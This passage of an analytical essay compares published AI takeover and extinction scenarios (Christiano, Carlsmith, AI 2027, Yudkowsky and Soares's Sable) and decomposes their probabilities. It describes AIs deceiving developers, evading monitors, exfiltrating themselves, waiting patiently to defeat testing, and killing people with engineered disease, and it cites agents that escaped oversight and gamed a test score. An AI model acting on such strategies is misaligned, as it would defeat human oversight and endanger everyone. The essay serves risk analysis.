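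Christiano largely agreed. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he conceded that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he expected people to lose before a robot army could defeat all of them, since "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". He thought a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year.

Christiano was less worried about robot armies in the first part, because he thought developers could probably train AI to avoid killing people, for instance by rewarding it for actions whose results look acceptable on video. Shulman pointed out that Christiano had written about AI systems that tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that in the most likely failures, people would have solved enough of the problem to prevent such obvious cheating for a long time. Shulman also imagined a partial takeover,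 in which AI systems and their robot armies rule the United States and China while Japan's robots still obey people.

Another commenter doubted the cascade of failures because the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might police one another. The commenter thought the systems would find it hard to coordinate a catastrophe if each had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. If that is right, the risk of a coordinated catastrophe depends a lot on how much machinery people entrust to any one system.

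Two years later, on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the loss of power as the result of delegation. Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done, and the AI could clearly stop them from reversing the change. The AI's physical power here comes from doing nearly everybody's job. In his 2026 statement on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano says more bluntly that most people could die. In 2019 he had discussed killing mainly in the comments.

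### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the worry about AI taking power into an argument whose steps people can dispute separately. He wrote it at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would allow it to do.
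2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
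6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability of the first premise at about 65% and of the whole argument at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the second figure to more than 10%.

That number is an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. People could live through that for a very long time, so the number is not an estimate of extinction. The sixth premise is a judgement about how good the future would be if AI systems ran it, rather than a description of an event. Someone who expected them to run it very well could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, also treats permanent disempowerment and existential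 catastrophe as separate claims.

The tasks in the first premise include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. An AI could do most of these from a computer. Its hardest physical problems come with the fifth premise, which requires power-seeking to succeed on a huge scale. Carlsmith lists 11 factors that would affect this, including money, computing power, secrecy, hacking, human labour and destructive weapons. He expects automated factories and weapons to be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need workers, and considers general-purpose robots especially important. But an AI could also get people to work for it through payment, persuasion or threats, and it might gain most of its power peacefully by selling useful goods and services.

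No single physical step is indispensable to this argument. Evidence that robots will remain clumsy would make the fifth premise less likely but would not refute it, because the AI could rely on people instead. The same flexibility makes the argument difficult to test. Carlsmith acknowledges that success would not be easy, because factories and laboratories are hard to hide, some research has to wait for physical experiments, and people might contain even quite harmful failures and then tighten the rules. In a war, an AI might survive attacks that kill people, but people would have the advantage of infrastructure that suits human bodies.

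### AI 2027: the robots come after the takeover

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month forecast that draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Humans die in one of its two endings, called "race". That ending begins after researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find signs that its AI, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company.

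In November and December 2027, Agent-5 wins the trust of managers, officials and military leaders by giving them excellent advice, and it trades favours. It considers a coup but decides against it, because people could probably still shut it down. Agent-5 has no robot workforce at this point. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. They add that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

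In the scenario, people carry out the first indispensable physical step towards extinction in 2028. The United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where AI plans everything and ordinary regulations don't apply. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high salaries. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories, and most of the new capacity goes into building more factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

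In this scenario, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty in 2029 that installs a joint successor, which secretly serves the two AIs' interests rather than people's. By the end of that year the robot economy hardly needs human workers. People live comfortably on a generous basic income, and everyone knows that the AI could overpower them. In mid-2030 the AI finds people in the way of its expansion and kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Drones kill the survivors, including those in bunkers and on submarines. The robots then spread through the solar system.

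The scenario includes drones to deal with the objection that some people always survive a plague. Finding the survivors means searching the whole planet, which takes a lot of machinery. In the scenario, the AI has this machinery because it has already run the world for more than two years.

The speed of the build-up is the least convincing part. The scenario has factories making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, within about a year of Agent-5's arrival. Denain and Rivière's higher estimate was 5 to 10 million humanoids a year after three years. The comparison isn't exact, because the zones produce many kinds of robot under superintelligent direction. If the build-up took ten years instead of two, events could still happen in the same order, but the AI would have to keep people trusting and obedient for much longer.

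In a note added in November 2025, the writers explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Their follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal rather than a new prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe it as a plan for about a decade of slower, more transparent development.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the AI could carry out the killing. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a disease could hardly spread around the world unnoticed if enough places were sequencing viruses in real time, and that a world on the verge of nanobots should be able to deploy such defences quickly. This is a good reply to a plague released by a rogue AI on rented servers, but it is much weaker against the AI in this ending, which has captured governments and the media by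 2030 and could presumably silence an alarm. Buterin's defence would require detectors that the AI didn't run and a government that still acted on their warnings.

### Sable: human hands, then androids, then molecules

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a story meant to make its argument more concrete, which SuperSummary's study guide recounts. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, whose way of thinking changes until the company's monitors no longer recognise dangerous thoughts. After Galvanic releases Sable to business customers, copies of it steal the files that define it. They run an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips that they pay for with stolen money or divert from existing server farms. By then oversight has failed, and the only physical activity has been the continued running of other people's computers.

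Sable spends the next few months collecting money and helpers. It befriends lonely people, does freelance work online and equips criminals. Through a human intermediary it also puts some advanced robots in a remote barn, but they play no part in the outbreak that follows. A researcher at a virology institute, who says an AI suggested the work, creates a virus that gets out and later gives people cancer. Creating the virus is the first physical step after Sable's escape that the scenario requires, and a person does it in an ordinary laboratory.

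Sable still depends on human industry, so it doesn't intend the plague to cause extinction. It wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, which would be about 830 million people today, with some 7.5 billion still alive. The survivors hand over their work to AI because so many workers are missing, and they devote every suitable chip to running Sable's smaller version, which designs their treatments. When the cancers return, factories start making androids to replace the dead.

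Short accounts often leave out these later stages. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Sable kills off humanity with a "mega–cancer". In SuperSummary's fuller account, a dwindling human population still runs the infrastructure alongside the androids three years after Sable's creation. Sable then learns to redesign its own mind and becomes superintelligent. In about a week it develops molecular factories, which lead to machines that build copies of themselves from common elements in the air. Humans then die, probably because the superintelligence kills them deliberately, but possibly because it boils the oceans to cool its power plants or blocks out the sunlight.

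In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, a plague weakens people, androids replace them, and self-copying machines finally make Earth uninhabitable. This order keeps the AI from killing its workforce too early, which would make it fail, but it also requires a fairly long series of physical steps to all succeed.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal publication Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) focuses on these successes. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power and that each obstacle in the story is also a chance to stop Sable. For example, laboratories could tighten their security. Billions of other AI agents might oppose Sable, and even a superhuman AI might take a long time to invent self-copying factories.

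Kraus also finds it hard to believe that a society with AI as capable as Sable would change so little in response to AI. In the book, Sable can already prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. Yet its world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody ever suspects that an autonomous AI might have caused the plague.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would happen in this order. They explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, and gone straight from the first chapter of the story to the last. That would have cut the helpers, the plague and the androids, but the superintelligence would still have needed someone or something to carry out its first experiments with molecules.

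*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that better security wouldn't save anyone. If governments secured the laboratories that make DNA, it says, a superintelligence could start a cult or buy robots to build its own laboratory. It also argues that any channel through which such an AI can do good lets it do harm. That seems true, but channels differ in how much they let the AI do. A cult can supply a few hundred workers, which isn't enough to create a chip industry unless the AI uses them to start something that grows by itself.

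AI in Context changed several details in its video of the story to make Sable resemble current AI. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario. The eight main changes it lists all concern Sable's thinking, training and use of other versions of itself, so the suggestion is much more plausible for the escape than for the androids or the molecular machines.

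Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, recalls in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that around 2005 people often argued that nobody would let an AI near a factory. He writes that the only reasonable response now is "lol", since investors will compete to build automated factories for it. He is probably right that companies will give AI access to factories, but those factories also have to run with no human workers before an AI can kill everyone without putting itself at risk.

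### The same scenarios without robots

The first part of Christiano's account would hardly change if robots never improved. Human police officers would record the misleading statistics and human drivers would deliver the goods, while AI made more and more of the decisions.

The second part would become less secure for the AI. Software could still bring down payments, communications and electricity all at once. But if the soldiers are human, a general whose messages no longer get through can send a written order by jeep. To keep power, the AI systems would need many people on their side. Christiano expects many humans to sympathise with them, so this is possible.

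Carlsmith's first four premises would still hold, since an AI could cause $1 trillion of damage through finance and hacking alone. The fifth would be less likely to hold, because the AI would have to keep millions of people working for it permanently.

If robots could not replace human workers, *AI 2027* would be the same until some point in 2028. Agent-5 would still have captured the government, and workers guided through glasses and smartphones would still be building its factories. After that, the AI would continue to need those workers to expand, so they would no longer be an obstacle to it. If it killed them, it would soon have no electricity. The story would probably end as a takeover, with people alive and under the AI's direction.

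Without robots, Sable could still escape and cause the plague, but it could not replace the dead with androids. It would have to keep enough people healthy to run the power stations and help with its experiments. Extinction would then depend entirely on molecular machines. If a few assistants in a laboratory could make the first ones, everyone could die without any ordinary robots being involved. If nobody can make such machines, this story also ends in takeover rather than extinction.

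### Fifteen entries compared

The table lists these scenarios with the other threat models discussed so far, ordered roughly from the mildest outcome to the most extreme. *What failure looks like* has two rows because its parts end in different outcomes. "Robots of its own" includes robots that an AI has taken from someone else.

| Threat model | Outcome | Physical step | Who supplies it | Does the AI need robots of its own? |
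|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) | Loss of oversight | Computers keep running | People who own or host them | No |
| Degrees of loss of control (Stix and colleagues) | Loss of oversight, up to extinction | Depends on the degree | People, or systems they connect to AI | No, except perhaps at the extreme |
| Hijacked robots (Vermeer and colleagues) | Mass deaths, with survivors | Vehicles, drones and robots attack | Owners who bought the machines | Yes |
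| *What failure looks like*, first part | Gradual disempowerment | Institutions carry on as usual | Their staff and machines | No |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Gradual disempowerment | Machines replace most workers | Companies and states | No, but companies and states need them |
| AI-enabled coups (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) | Seizure of power by people | Someone uses or threatens force | Soldiers or military robots | No, but the plotters may |
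| *What failure looks like*, second part | Takeover | Automated systems stop obeying | People who automated them | Not at first |
| Power-seeking AI (Carlsmith) | Permanent disempowerment | No single step | People or automated infrastructure | Not necessarily |
| AIs defeating humanity (Karnofsky) | Takeover by force | Safe premises, then weapons | Human allies, then factories | Not at first, but probably for the fighting |
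| Omnicidal futures (Critch and Tsimerman) | Death of all or almost all humans | War, disease or starvation | States, companies, individuals or machines | Only in some of the stories |
| Extinction report (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon) | Extinction | Disease reaches everyone, or gases overheat the planet | People at first | Probably for disease, perhaps not for heating |
| Robot economy (Turchin) | Extinction and replacement | Industry as large as the world's | Robots in a captured country | Yes |
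| Sable (SuperSummary) | Extinction and replacement | Laboratory work, androids, molecular machines | A researcher, then machines | Yes, or molecular machines |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Extinction and replacement | Factories, then disease and drones | Human workers, then robots | Yes |
| Self-sufficient AI (Cotra and Lee) | Replacement, if humans die | Mines, chip plants and power stations run without people | Robots | Yes |

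In the rows about losing oversight, an AI needs no robots except in the most extreme cases. In the rows about takeover, it can usually start with people and with machines people have already automated, and it needs robots mainly if people refuse to obey. Wherever AI outlives humanity, it needs machines that can do all the essential physical work. This may help explain why, as Clara Collier writes in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, people who work on AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence could dominate the world, but extinction is more controversial.

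Several rows don't fit the pattern. Hijacking robots requires a great deal of machinery but leaves most people alive and their governments in place. Conversely, overheating the planet could cause extinction even if human workers ran the chemical plants. The AI would need no robots for this if it accepted its own destruction too.

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, may take more robots than a violent coup, because machines have to replace workers throughout the economy, while a coup might need only enough force to hold a capital. But companies and governments own the robots, and no AI has to seize them. The amount of machinery in a scenario is therefore a poor guide to how much of it an AI must control.

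The 15 rows are also not independent evidence, because many of these writers know and borrow from one another. Carlsmith thanks Christiano for discussion, and both Carlsmith and Karnofsky use Cotra's forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to Forethought, where Davidson and Hadshar work, for an account of how a robot economy grows. If they have all overlooked an easy way to kill everyone, or overestimated how long people will obey a machine, the mistake could affect half the rows.

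## How the three outcomes are connected

People often give a single probability that AI will wipe out humanity. That probability combines several judgements, because in most published scenarios extinction comes at the end of a series of events. Two people can give very different figures because they disagree about just one event, and may spend a long time arguing about the others.

### Three probabilities in one

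Write L for loss of oversight, T for takeover and E for extinction. If a catastrophe passes through all three, then

P(E) = P(L) × P(T given L) × P(E given T).

Here P(T given L) is the probability that AI takes over if people have lost oversight of it, and P(E given T) is the probability that everyone dies if AI has taken over. P(E given T) therefore applies to a world in which AI has just defeated or outmanoeuvred every government, and such an AI would probably be far more capable than today's.

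P(L) depends heavily on what counts as losing oversight. If brief incidents count, P(L) is already 1, because OpenAI's agents escaped oversight in July 2026. But few such incidents would lead to takeover, so P(T given L) would have to be lower. Broadening the definition of L therefore changes both factors but not their product.

The following example uses invented numbers. Anna, Ben and Carla each estimate the three factors for the next 30 years.

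| | P(L) | P(T given L) | P(E given T) | Takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Carla | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.024 |

Suppose Anna and Ben agree on how likely an AI takeover is, but Anna thinks extinction is eight times as likely as Ben does. She expects an AI that ruled the world to build enough robots to do without people. Ben expects robots to stay clumsy for decades, so the AI would have to keep its human workers alive. To resolve their disagreement, they would need to discuss how soon robots could match human hands and run chip plants, rather than whether an AI could deceive its developers.

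Carla also doubts that AI will have the robots, but she thinks that soldiers and electricians would refuse to serve an AI that could not replace them. A lack of robots would then block takeover as well as extinction, so her figure for takeover falls to 0.03. Her last factor is high despite her doubts about robots because, if an AI can hardly ever take over without robots, one that has taken over almost certainly has them.

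Ben and Carla have similar figures for extinction, so a survey that asked only about extinction would group them together, even though Ben thinks takeover is five times as likely as Carla does. They would also react differently to new evidence. If someone built a cheap robot that could repair a substation, Ben would raise his last factor and Carla would raise her middle one.

Anna and Ben can narrow down the source of their disagreement further by asking whether an AI that took over would have enough robots. Suppose both think that extinction would follow 85% of takeovers with the robots and 5% of takeovers without them. If *r* is the share of takeovers in which the AI has the robots, P(E given T) is 0.85*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*). Anna's estimate of 0.8 then implies that *r* is about 94%, and Ben's estimate of 0.1 implies that it is about 6%. If they agreed about *r*, they would have to disagree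 about something else, such as whether the AI would have any reason to kill people.

### Published estimates of the last step

Carlsmith published a chain of this kind. He assigns its six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. None of the premises is about extinction, so the chain contains no estimate of the probability of extinction given takeover.

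In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of literal extinction, and that on average about half of the people then alive would die. Extinction here means that the takeover causes everyone's death within 300 years. Hubinger's estimate uses a decade, so the two are not directly comparable.

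Greenblatt's 25% estimate depends mainly on whether the AIs would bother to spare people, and hardly at all on robots. Greenblatt defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, and assumes that they would then expand their industry until people could not survive it, unless something made them hold back. Ben's objection concerns an AI that rules but can't replace its human workers, a case that Greenblatt's estimate mostly leaves aside.

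Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even slight concern for people might therefore be enough for the AIs to spare them. The AIs might also spare people because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to spare people at perhaps 85%, but sees about a 20% chance that a small motive would fail, for example because rival AIs were racing one another and none could risk a delay. After some adjustments, this gives a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. AIs that want to kill people add 4%, and killing during the takeover adds about 5%.

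In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, and put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover closer to 50% than 99%.

John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt on LessWrong in 2026, expects either few deaths or the deaths of nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or have to exterminate them. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of those that do kill someone kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers without killing them all. Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over.

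The comparison gives some reason to expect few intermediate outcomes, but it is less convincing about the last survivors, because passengers all share one aircraft while humanity is spread over a planet. Levin's overall figure of 29% for the worst result also includes cases where the AI keeps a tiny remnant of people in zoo-like conditions, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone.

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses sets of events that an AI takeover or extinction might resemble to estimate the expected degree of AI control over the world and the probability of human extinction. The first estimate is far higher than the second. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and warns that it depends on subjective choices, but the result fits the view that the starting estimate of P(E given T), the probability of extinction given takeover, should not be close to 1.

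### Catastrophes that skip a step

Takeover implies loss of oversight more or less by definition, because an AI that its developers could still switch off would not hold decisive power. Extinction does not imply either takeover or loss of oversight.

A doomsday cult could ask an obedient AI to design a disease, then make and release the disease itself. The cult would know what its AI was doing and could stop it at any time. Or a laboratory might use AI to design a virus for vaccine research, overlook a mistake and let the virus escape. In both cases, the AI would do what its users asked and would not take power. To cause extinction, the disease would still have to reach every survivor, which is especially hard to imagine by accident.

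People can also lose their power without a loss of oversight or an AI takeover. In an AI-enabled coup, the plotters rule and the AI obeys them. Most citizens would be as powerless as if an AI ruled, but better oversight of the AI would not help them, since the plotters would be overseeing it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accordingly list misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian rule as separate dangers alongside loss of control. (Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and is not the Barnett of the 2022 bet.) They also rate each danger under different policies, and by their ratings a policy that lowers one risk can raise another. They think a US national project to build advanced AI and control it worldwide would carry a low risk of misuse but high risks of war, loss of control and authoritarian rule. They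 rate the risk of misuse as high and the risk of war as medium if governments mostly leave AI companies alone.

The full equation needs another term:

P(E) = P(L) × P(T given L) × P(E given T) + P(E without T).

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* splits its probabilities in a similar way, and warns against dropping a branch without explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. Suppose Anna and Ben both put extinction without takeover at 0.01. Anna's total probability of extinction rises from 0.12 to 0.13, and Ben's rises from 0.015 to 0.025. Extinction without takeover then makes up about 8% of Anna's total and 40% of Ben's. If Ben wants to prevent extinction, he therefore has good reason to focus much of his effort on cults and laboratories.

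Mass deaths can also come before a takeover. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a plague kills about 800 million people before the takeover and helps to cause it, because the survivors hand their work to AI.

### Definitions that join the outcomes

Some writers define loss of control to include the later outcomes. Barnett and Scher describe it as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with people's interests, "which likely results in human extinction". Under this definition, loss of control is already a takeover, so P(T given L) is 1. They describe extinction as likely rather than certain, so P(E given T) can still be below 1.

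*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reserves its strictest degree of loss of control for events such as extinction. The researchers left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain for their method. Their scale therefore goes from expensive disasters to the end of humanity, with no step between them for a world in which AI rules living people.

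*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a "sudden loss of control" in three steps: a superintelligent AI exists, it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humans go extinct. The second step would require a weapons laboratory and a drone factory, though the label mentions only control. This physical requirement is easy to overlook, perhaps because, as the paper observes, discussions of sudden loss of control tend to concentrate on preventing or aligning superintelligence and offer fewer concrete scenarios.

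There is good reason to use a single term for the three outcomes if MIRI's researchers are right that one leads to the next. That would show governments what is at stake, whereas describing only the loss of control would leave out the harm that follows. Barrett and colleagues connect the outcomes but keep them distinct. They write that loss of control opens up pathways to existential risks, so readers can ask how likely each pathway is.

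Defining "loss of control" as extinction doesn't make extinction more likely to follow from a loss of oversight. People who define it that way need another term for an agent that hides on a rented server, and they still have to estimate how often such an agent would go on to kill everyone. Combined estimates cause the same problem because they don't show how likely each outcome is. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a p(doom) of 2.6% for misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". That could mean 2.5% for extinction and 0.1% for disempowerment alone, or the reverse. Evidence about robots would matter much more to someone who held the first view.

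### An AI that moves very fast

Even if the three outcomes are defined separately, they could follow one another too quickly for the difference to matter. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI as an extinction threat, takes roughly this position. It compares a superintelligence, at minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and make about 200 years of scientific progress each week. MIRI expects such an AI to beat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the 11th century.

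MIRI expects this AI to prefer very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments and build things far faster than machines of human size. If these copied themselves exponentially, their waste and heat could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. The AI would not have to wait for good humanoid robots, so today's shortage of robots would protect people very little, and counting robots in factories would give them no warning.

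MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. For the chain alone to produce that figure, every factor has to be above 0.9. Three factors of 0.97, for example, give about 0.91. MIRI therefore has to be very confident about the physical step as well as the AI's goals.

If an AI thinks much faster than people, the physical work would take less time but would still have to be done. MIRI concedes that a civilisation that thinks 10,000 times as fast would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times as fast, just as a car that is 100 times as fast would not make grocery shopping 100 times as fast. But MIRI expects an AI to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are slow and expensive.

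Suppose human researchers would need 50 rounds of experiments to make a self-copying machine, each round depends on the last, and the cells involved take a week to grow. They would need at least 50 weeks. An AI that needed only five rounds would still need five weeks, even if it did all its thinking in seconds. With nearly perfect simulations, it might need only one week. Nobody knows how many rounds an AI could skip. Space probes sometimes fail even though their designers know the relevant physics very well.

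So a person can believe that AI could think very fast and still doubt that extinction would follow within months, if they doubt that a laboratory could produce such machines. It would be harder to doubt that extinction could follow eventually. As the Existential Risk Observatory argued in its reply to RAND, an AI that already governed could take its time and might spend 50 years building ordinary robots. P(E given T) could therefore reasonably be low over the first year after a takeover and high over the first century.

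How quickly a loss of oversight could lead to takeover matters most for what people can do about the danger. If, within days of oversight failing, an AI could have weapons that nobody could resist, plans to stop it after that failure would be useless, and people would have to prevent the failure itself. But loss of oversight requires the least physical capability of the three outcomes, so it is the hardest to prevent by keeping machines away from AI.

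### An AI that waits

A slower AI creates the opposite problem. If Cotra is right in Planned Obsolescence that an AI must be self-sufficient before it kills everyone, an AI that still needs people has reason to wait, and probably to keep them happy with it. MIRI expects a superintelligence to be "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively. Greenblatt adds that sparing people might help it keep human allies for a while.

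Carlsmith describes how this could defeat testing. A misaligned system might behave well on almost every input and seek power only when its chance of success was high enough. As such systems got better at predicting the results of their actions, they would make fewer of the mistakes that lead people to correct them, and their good behaviour would become weaker evidence of alignment. People might also get better at detecting misalignment, so testing would not necessarily fail.

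Another invented example shows how much weaker the evidence from a quiet year is if a hostile AI would be patient. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a widely used AI is secretly working against people, and that a harmless AI gets through 99% of years without a serious incident. If a hostile AI would be rash and cause a serious incident in half of all years, one quiet year would lower the 20% to about 11%. If it would be patient and get through 95% of years quietly, a quiet year would lower the 20% only to about 19%. In the patient case, a company could have a perfect safety record and learn almost nothing from it about whether it was still in control.

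This is a serious objection to taking comfort from the high physical requirement of extinction, but the distinction between extinction and loss of oversight still holds. The AI has a reason to wait only if killing everyone requires machines it doesn't have, and it might be able to escape oversight years before it has them. During those years people would be safe from extermination by that AI, but they might already have lost their chance to correct it.

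Waiting is also risky for the AI. Its developers might retrain it or replace it with a system that has different goals, or a rival AI might seize power first. Some AIs may not be calculating enough to wait. Levin argues that when current systems defy people, they are usually hallucinating or acting out a malicious character, and expects a significant share of future failures to be irrational too. An irrational system might try to kill everyone even if that meant destroying itself. OpenAI's agents were not patient when they attacked Hugging Face for a test score. Incidents like that can reveal rash systems, but to find patient ones, people need a way to look inside an AI or test it without its knowledge.

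### Existential catastrophe without extinction

Even if no AI could kill every human in the next 50 years, that would not make the overall risk small, because the usual definitions of existential catastrophe include much more than extinction.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) counts a risk as existential if it could end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or permanently destroy most of its potential. Extinction is only one of his four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity never reaches its full technological potential, reaches it in a badly flawed way, or reaches it and then ruins its prospects. His earlier article, *Existential Risks*, compares such losses to a life sentence in prison, which can end a person's prospects as death does.

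*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) similarly includes a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has permanently collapsed, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Permanent rule by an AI that did not care about people would probably count as such a dystopia. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a version with human rulers, in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to control the whole world for ever.

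In the example, Ben can be right about robots and still have good reason to worry. He puts the probability of takeover at 0.15 and that of extinction through takeover at only 0.015. If he thinks that 60% of takeovers would permanently ruin humanity's future, including those that ended in extinction, the risk of existential catastrophe from takeover is 0.09, six times his figure for extinction.

Robots do affect whether a takeover would be permanent. An AI that needed human electricians in its first year would be vulnerable to a general strike, and if it still needed them after 300 years, it would have had to prevent or survive every strike in between. Ben might therefore lower the 60% to 30%, which would reduce the risk to 0.045, still three times his figure for extinction. Greaves points out that people living just after a takeover could not be certain whether it would last, so they might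 disagree for a long time about whether the catastrophe had already happened.

Human extinction could also occur without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not only the human species. If AI systems replaced people and went on to live rich and happy lives, some philosophers would not count that as an existential catastrophe. Greaves agrees that replacement need not be one from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are intelligent and capable of well-being, or create others who are. An AI that took over by killing people would give little reason to expect such a good outcome. But because the outcome is possible, P(E) can't serve as a minimum for existential risk without a judgement about what comes after humans.

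How much the probability of extinction given takeover matters depends partly on what someone values. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between a war that killed 99% of people and one that killed everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a billion years. If an AI ruled the survivors permanently, much of that future might be lost anyway. Greenblatt therefore thinks that whether extinction after takeover is 10% or 90% likely shouldn't change most people's actions much. The difference would matter a great deal to someone who mainly wants their children to live.
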